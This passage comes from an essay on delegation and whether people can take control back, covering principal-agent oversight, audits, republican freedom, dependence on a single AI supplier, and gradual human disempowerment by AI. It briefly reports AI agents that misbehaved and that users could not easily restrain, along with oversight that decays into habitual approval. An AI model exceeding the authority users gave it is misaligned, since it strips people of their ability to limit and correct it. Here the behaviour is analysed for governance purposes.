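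Spending is a favourable case for Kiewiet and McCubbins's argument, because most agencies have to ask Congress for new money every year. The cooperative's manager has a full reserve fund, so he or she does not have to ask for anything. A *sunset* provision, under which a delegate's authority expires unless the principal renews it, could restore the need to ask. Members would then take power back by doing nothing. But if the lifts would stop when the manager's contract ran out, members would probably renew it on almost any terms.

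McCubbins concludes that delegation becomes abdication when the principal and the delegate want different things and the principal has no effective check on the delegate. He and Arthur Lupia argue that delegation can succeed if the principal can tell helpful actions from harmful ones, or if the delegate has a reason to care about the principal's welfare. The second condition often depends on the first. For example, paying a manager a bonus for low repair bills works only if somebody can tell real savings from postponed repairs.

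A delegate can hold a lot of power under arrangements like these. In 1997 the British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. The government still sets the inflation target, and the bank publishes how each member of its rate-setting committee voted. The bank's governor must write an open letter if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. In extreme circumstances, the Treasury can take the power back for a limited time.

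### Inspections and complaints

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways of checking on a delegate. The principal can search for problems (a *police patrol*) or wait for the people affected to complain (a *fire alarm*).

McCubbins argues that legislators have good reason to prefer "fire alarms", which means responding to complaints about agencies instead of looking for problems themselves. They spend no time on problems that nobody minds, and they can take credit for fixing the ones people complain about. American law makes it easier to raise an alarm, because agencies must announce that they are considering a new policy, invite comments and address the evidence they receive. A Congress that rarely investigates agencies may therefore still control them.

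But delegation that suits legislators may not suit the public. McCubbins notes that members of Congress lose little when scattered groups fail to speak up, because such groups seldom influence elections either. These are often the people Downs would expect to stay ignorant.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who must verify too many of an AI system's steps may start approving them by habit. It also warns against creating a *moral crumple zone*, in which a person with no real control is there only to take the blame.

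Random inspections avoid much of this work. Suppose the cooperative signs 40 contracts a year and auditing each one costs £1,000, or £40,000 for all of them. If the manager could gain £10,000 by padding a contract but would lose a job worth £100,000 if caught, auditing five at random, for £5,000, would be enough. A padded contract would have a one-in-eight chance of being audited, so the manager would lose £12,500 on average by padding it. This works only if the members would dismiss a manager they caught.

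Benjamin Olken compared inspections with public participation in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were building roads. He measured corruption by comparing what officials said they had spent with engineers' estimates of the true cost. Projects usually had a 4% chance of a government audit. Telling officials that their project would certainly be audited reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points. Inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average. But the audits also led to officials' relatives getting more of the jobs on the projects.

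Complaint systems are especially likely to fail when the central actor pays the people who would complain. The cooperative's lift engineer may be the first to notice an inflated contract. But the engineer, the roofer and the bookkeeper all make their living from work the manager hands out, so the manager does not have to threaten them to keep them quiet.

The silence of contractors who depend on the manager can mislead everyone else. Suppose the manager overcharges in one year out of ten, and contractors never raise a false alarm. If independent contractors would report overcharging 80% of the time, a year without complaints would lower the chance that the manager overcharged that year from 10% to about 2%. If dependent contractors would report it only 5% of the time, the chance would fall only to about 9.5%. Members who wrongly thought their contractors were independent would therefore put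 the risk at less than a quarter of its true level.

The Indonesian experiment offers some evidence of this. In some villages, residents received anonymous comment forms about the road project. The forms reduced missing spending where schools sent them out, but not where neighbourhood heads did.

### The kindly master

A central actor may have the power to harm people and never use it. Philosophers disagree about whether those people are free.

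In the standard example, a kind master leaves a slave alone. *Republican* philosophers, named after the Roman republic, still consider the slave unfree because the master could interfere at any time. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) describes people as *dominated* when someone else can interfere in their choices more or less at will. His modern example is an employer who could fire an employee for talking about politics but chooses not to, so the employee can speak only with the employer's permission.

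Liberals who define freedom as the absence of interference seem forced to call a slave largely free if the master leaves them alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) sets out their reply. A slave who has to flatter the master to be left alone cannot both speak frankly and go where they like, so they have fewer combinations of actions to choose from. They also face a higher risk of future interference than a person with no master. On this view, power over someone reduces their freedom only if there is some risk that it will be used.

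Even a small yearly risk adds up. If there is a 1% chance each year that the cooperative's kind manager turns hostile or a hostile successor takes over, the chance of this happening within 30 years is about 26%.

Republican theorists answer that a low risk of interference is not enough. A wife is still under her husband's power if law and custom would let him restrict her, even if he is kind and would never do it. Pettit thinks people in her position have two separate reasons for concern: the chance of interference, which is smaller if the husband is kind, and his power over her, which his kindness does not reduce.

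Republicans face the difficulty that interference is always possible. A stranger could stab anyone in the street, and a large enough group could gang up on anybody. If these possibilities made people unfree, nobody would be free. Pettit replies that a hostile group that might form is different from one that already has power over someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dispute as unsettled.

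It also describes a republican test that could be useful in practice. Suppose everybody learned for certain that a particular husband was kind. In a society where husbands usually control their wives, employers might then offer his wife a job, which would show that his power had been holding her back. In a society where husbands do not usually interfere, the news would change nothing. Likewise, if members of the cooperative would speak more freely after learning that their manager never takes revenge, the manager's power was already affecting them. Critics object that this test only picks out cases where interference is unlikely, which is the same standard liberals use.

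The two views lead to different questions about a generous central actor, such as an AI company that pays everyone an income and has never missed a payment. A liberal would ask how likely the company is to stop paying, given that its owner could change, while a republican would ask whether people could make it continue.

Suppose a legal safeguard would cost each person £20 a year and remove a 1-in-10,000 annual risk of losing £10,000. The risk costs each person £1 a year on average. A liberal who counted only the risk would reject the safeguard, while a republican might buy it. The liberal view gives better guidance on how much to spend, but the republican view doesn't require anyone to guess the company's intentions, which outsiders usually cannot do well. When nobody knows the risk, liberals and republicans would probably both favour some safeguard.

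Republican theorists do not object to every unequal relationship. Pettit is concerned with important choices, such as where to live and what to say. He suggests that people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Tenants could still do this if a building manager chose everyone's boiler, but not if the manager could evict critics.

Pettit does not expect people to win every dispute. Residents who get a new prison near their homes should have reason to think it was just "tough luck", meaning a fair system would have made the same decision even if no official had wished them ill.

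### Four conditions for taking control back

The slave cannot dismiss the master, but people who delegate can sometimes replace their delegate. Delegation is *revocable* if four conditions hold:

1. **Someone independent can notice** when the delegate serves people badly.
2. **People can contest** a decision without risking their home or income, and someone has to answer them.
3. **An alternative exists**, such as another supplier or people who can do the work themselves.
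4. **Switching is affordable**, in time and disruption as well as money.

The table applies these conditions to three cases.

| | Cooperative after ten years | Workplace pension fund | State with one AI supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent notice | Poor, as only the manager fully understands the accounts | Fair, if the trustees' advisers do not also sell fund management | Poor, if auditors use the same AI |
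| Contest | Members can vote, but few attend | Trustees can, though ordinary members have little say | Ministers can, but citizens' appeals may go back to the same system |
| Alternative | Probably another management firm | Many investment firms | A few suppliers at most |
| Affordable switching | Not for several years | Usually, for the trustees | Only if the state prepared for it |

The cooperative has the strongest formal rights of the three, but those rights help its members least because the other conditions are so weak. Changing managers would be much easier if the members had copies of the contracts and passwords and a written guide to the accounts. They could ask for these while they are still on good terms with the manager.

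In most British workplace pension funds, members must be able to nominate at least a third of the trustees. The trustees can dismiss an investment firm, so members who never read a report may still be well protected. But in 2018 Britain's competition authority found that some investment consultants advising trustees steered them towards the consultants' own fund-management services. It then required trustees to seek competing bids before first handing over control of a fifth or more of a fund's assets.

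The state is in the worst position if one company's AI pays benefits, checks tax returns and drafts replies to complaints. The government could cancel the contract, but pensioners would still expect to be paid on time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) finds a similar problem on a smaller scale. In the incidents it examines, users could easily give an AI agent authority but had almost no way to limit that authority. When an agent misbehaved, companies often cut back the whole feature for everyone. People who regained control generally did so from outside, such as through an administrator or a second device.

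The paper adds that an action is reversible only if the system's designers planned for it to be undone. A benefits system that deletes old records as it updates them cannot restore them later. Before signing the contract, a government would therefore need to settle how to undo the AI's decisions.

States already depend on single suppliers in other fields. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, later said he had refused an emergency request to extend the service to Sevastopol for an attack on Russia's fleet. Ukraine had no comparable service.

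A government can pay to keep an alternative available. In the 1970s and 1980s the US Air Force was unhappy with the fighter engines it bought from Pratt & Whitney. It funded a rival engine from General Electric and began to split its orders between the two companies in 1984. It had to pay for a second design and maintain two kinds of engine, but it could now move orders from one company to the other.

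### When a loss becomes permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have now from the chance that they will keep or regain it. A state that relies on one AI supplier for five years while training its own staff may have little influence now but a good chance of recovering it. They also argue that failing to recover influence by a certain date does not prove the loss is permanent. Anyone who claims it is permanent has to explain why every realistic means of recovery will remain unavailable.

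Kulveit and colleagues claim that the disempowerment they describe would be global and permanent, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. They argue that rivals would displace anyone who resisted the pressure to replace people with AI. This explains why recovery would be difficult, but it establishes permanence only if the competition never eases. A worldwide agreement could end the competition, though people who had lost influence might be unable to reach one.

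It is also unclear what counts as a realistic way back. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes a *reversibility threshold*, beyond which rebuilding human expertise would be so expensive that institutions would have no good reason to do it. People could still rebuild it in principle, but if nobody will ever have a reason to, it seems fair to call the loss permanent in practice. The paper does not say where the threshold lies.

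Counting only permanent losses of control is sensible when deciding whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but too lenient when deciding what to delegate. If people need 40 years to recover control, someone who was 50 when they lost it will probably never get it back.

### Paying for independent scrutiny

Most proposed remedies help meet only one or two of the four conditions. Independent scrutiny, for example, mainly helps people notice problems, and there is good evidence that who pays for it matters.

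In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a different system with 473 factories. In the reformed group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it did not isolate the effect of paying auditors from a central fund.

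Groups that contest decisions need money too. McCubbins describes how the US Consumer Product Safety Commission originally had to let outside groups write its safety rules but could not afford to cover their costs. Only groups willing to pay their own costs took part, including manufacturer-sponsored testing bodies.

Stronger rights to contest decisions can also slow them down. A 1969 law required American agencies to assess the environmental effects of their projects and made it easier for environmental groups to sue the agencies. Companies ordered no new nuclear plants between 1978 and 1985. McCubbins largely attributes this to the law, but slower growth in electricity demand and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island probably contributed a lot.

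An auditor might become a new central actor. Pettit considers a similar worry about citizens who together control their government, and replies that a group can have the means to do one thing but not another. Drivers can all keep to the rules of the road without having any way to organise an attack on cyclists. By the same reasoning, an auditor who can publish reports but cannot spend money or dismiss anyone poses a fairly limited danger.

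### Disclosure duties

Disclosure also helps people notice problems, provided somebody reads and spreads the information. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2008) studied Brazilian towns that the federal government had chosen by lottery for audits. Voters were less likely to re-elect mayors whose audits had revealed corruption, especially in towns with a local radio station. But Thad Dunning and colleagues (2019) combined six coordinated experiments that gave voters information about their politicians, and found no average effect on how people voted. Publishing an AI company's test results may achieve little unless journalists or rival experts have a reason to study them.

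A stricter rule makes the central actor prove its case. American drug companies must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. A 1976 law, by contrast, required the government to show that a chemical was dangerous before restricting it, and McCubbins reports that the government almost never succeeded. The stricter rule also has a drawback. McCubbins notes that fewer new drugs reached the market in the United States than in other countries.

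### Citizens' assemblies

A *citizens' assembly* brings together randomly chosen people to study a question and make recommendations. Vergne's *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes standing assemblies to oversee advanced AI, because elections are too infrequent to keep up with it.

Assemblies directly address rational ignorance. If the cooperative let 13 randomly chosen members pick the roofer, each would have about a 23% chance of casting the deciding vote under the coin-toss assumption, compared with 2.5% in a vote of all 1,001, and so nine times as much reason to read the bids. But a dishonest roofer would need to win over only seven people, and whoever chose the experts briefing the members would gain influence.

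The results of a citizens' assembly depend on what happens to its recommendations. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended in 2017 that the country remove its constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. In France, 150 citizens met over seven weekends in 2019–20 and made 149 proposals on climate policy. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass their proposals on "without filter", but in 2021 the members gave the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10. Vergne says that more than 60% of the proposals are now policy.

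An assembly that the government can ignore may even do harm. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* warns of *legitimacy laundering*, in which formal channels for objections make institutions look responsive and so help them delegate more to AI. The argument is theoretical, but the cooperative could guard against this risk by requiring a vote of all members whenever the manager rejects an assembly's advice.

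### Wider access to the best AI

Better AI could serve the first and third conditions by helping people check a central actor's work and perhaps do some of it themselves. But if everyone uses the same company's model, they only replace their reliance on the central actor with reliance on that company. A company with a thousand times as much computing power as a citizens' group could also run a thousand copies of the model for each one the group runs.

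A company could give up this control by publishing a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Others could then run the model without the company's permission. Their access would be secure because nobody could take the weights back, even if criminals used them.

### Shares and dividends

Having their own money helps people afford to switch, go on strike or take a case to court. A payment that a government can cut, like Alaska's dividend, gives them less security than property they own outright, because the government would have to override ownership rights to take the property instead of just changing a budget.

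However, people who are free to sell or hand over their property might not keep it. In 1992 Czechoslovakia let citizens buy vouchers cheaply and exchange them for shares in state companies. Citizens entrusted about 70% of their voucher points to investment funds. Although ownership was widely spread at first, control soon passed to a few fund managers, and the managers of some funds later stripped companies of their assets.

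A country could give everyone shares in AI companies and forbid people to sell them. That would keep ownership widely spread, but in an emergency, people could draw only on the income from their shares. It would not give them much control over the companies either. Shares without votes would give people no way to contest a decision, and people whose shares carried votes would have as little reason to vote as small shareholders do now.
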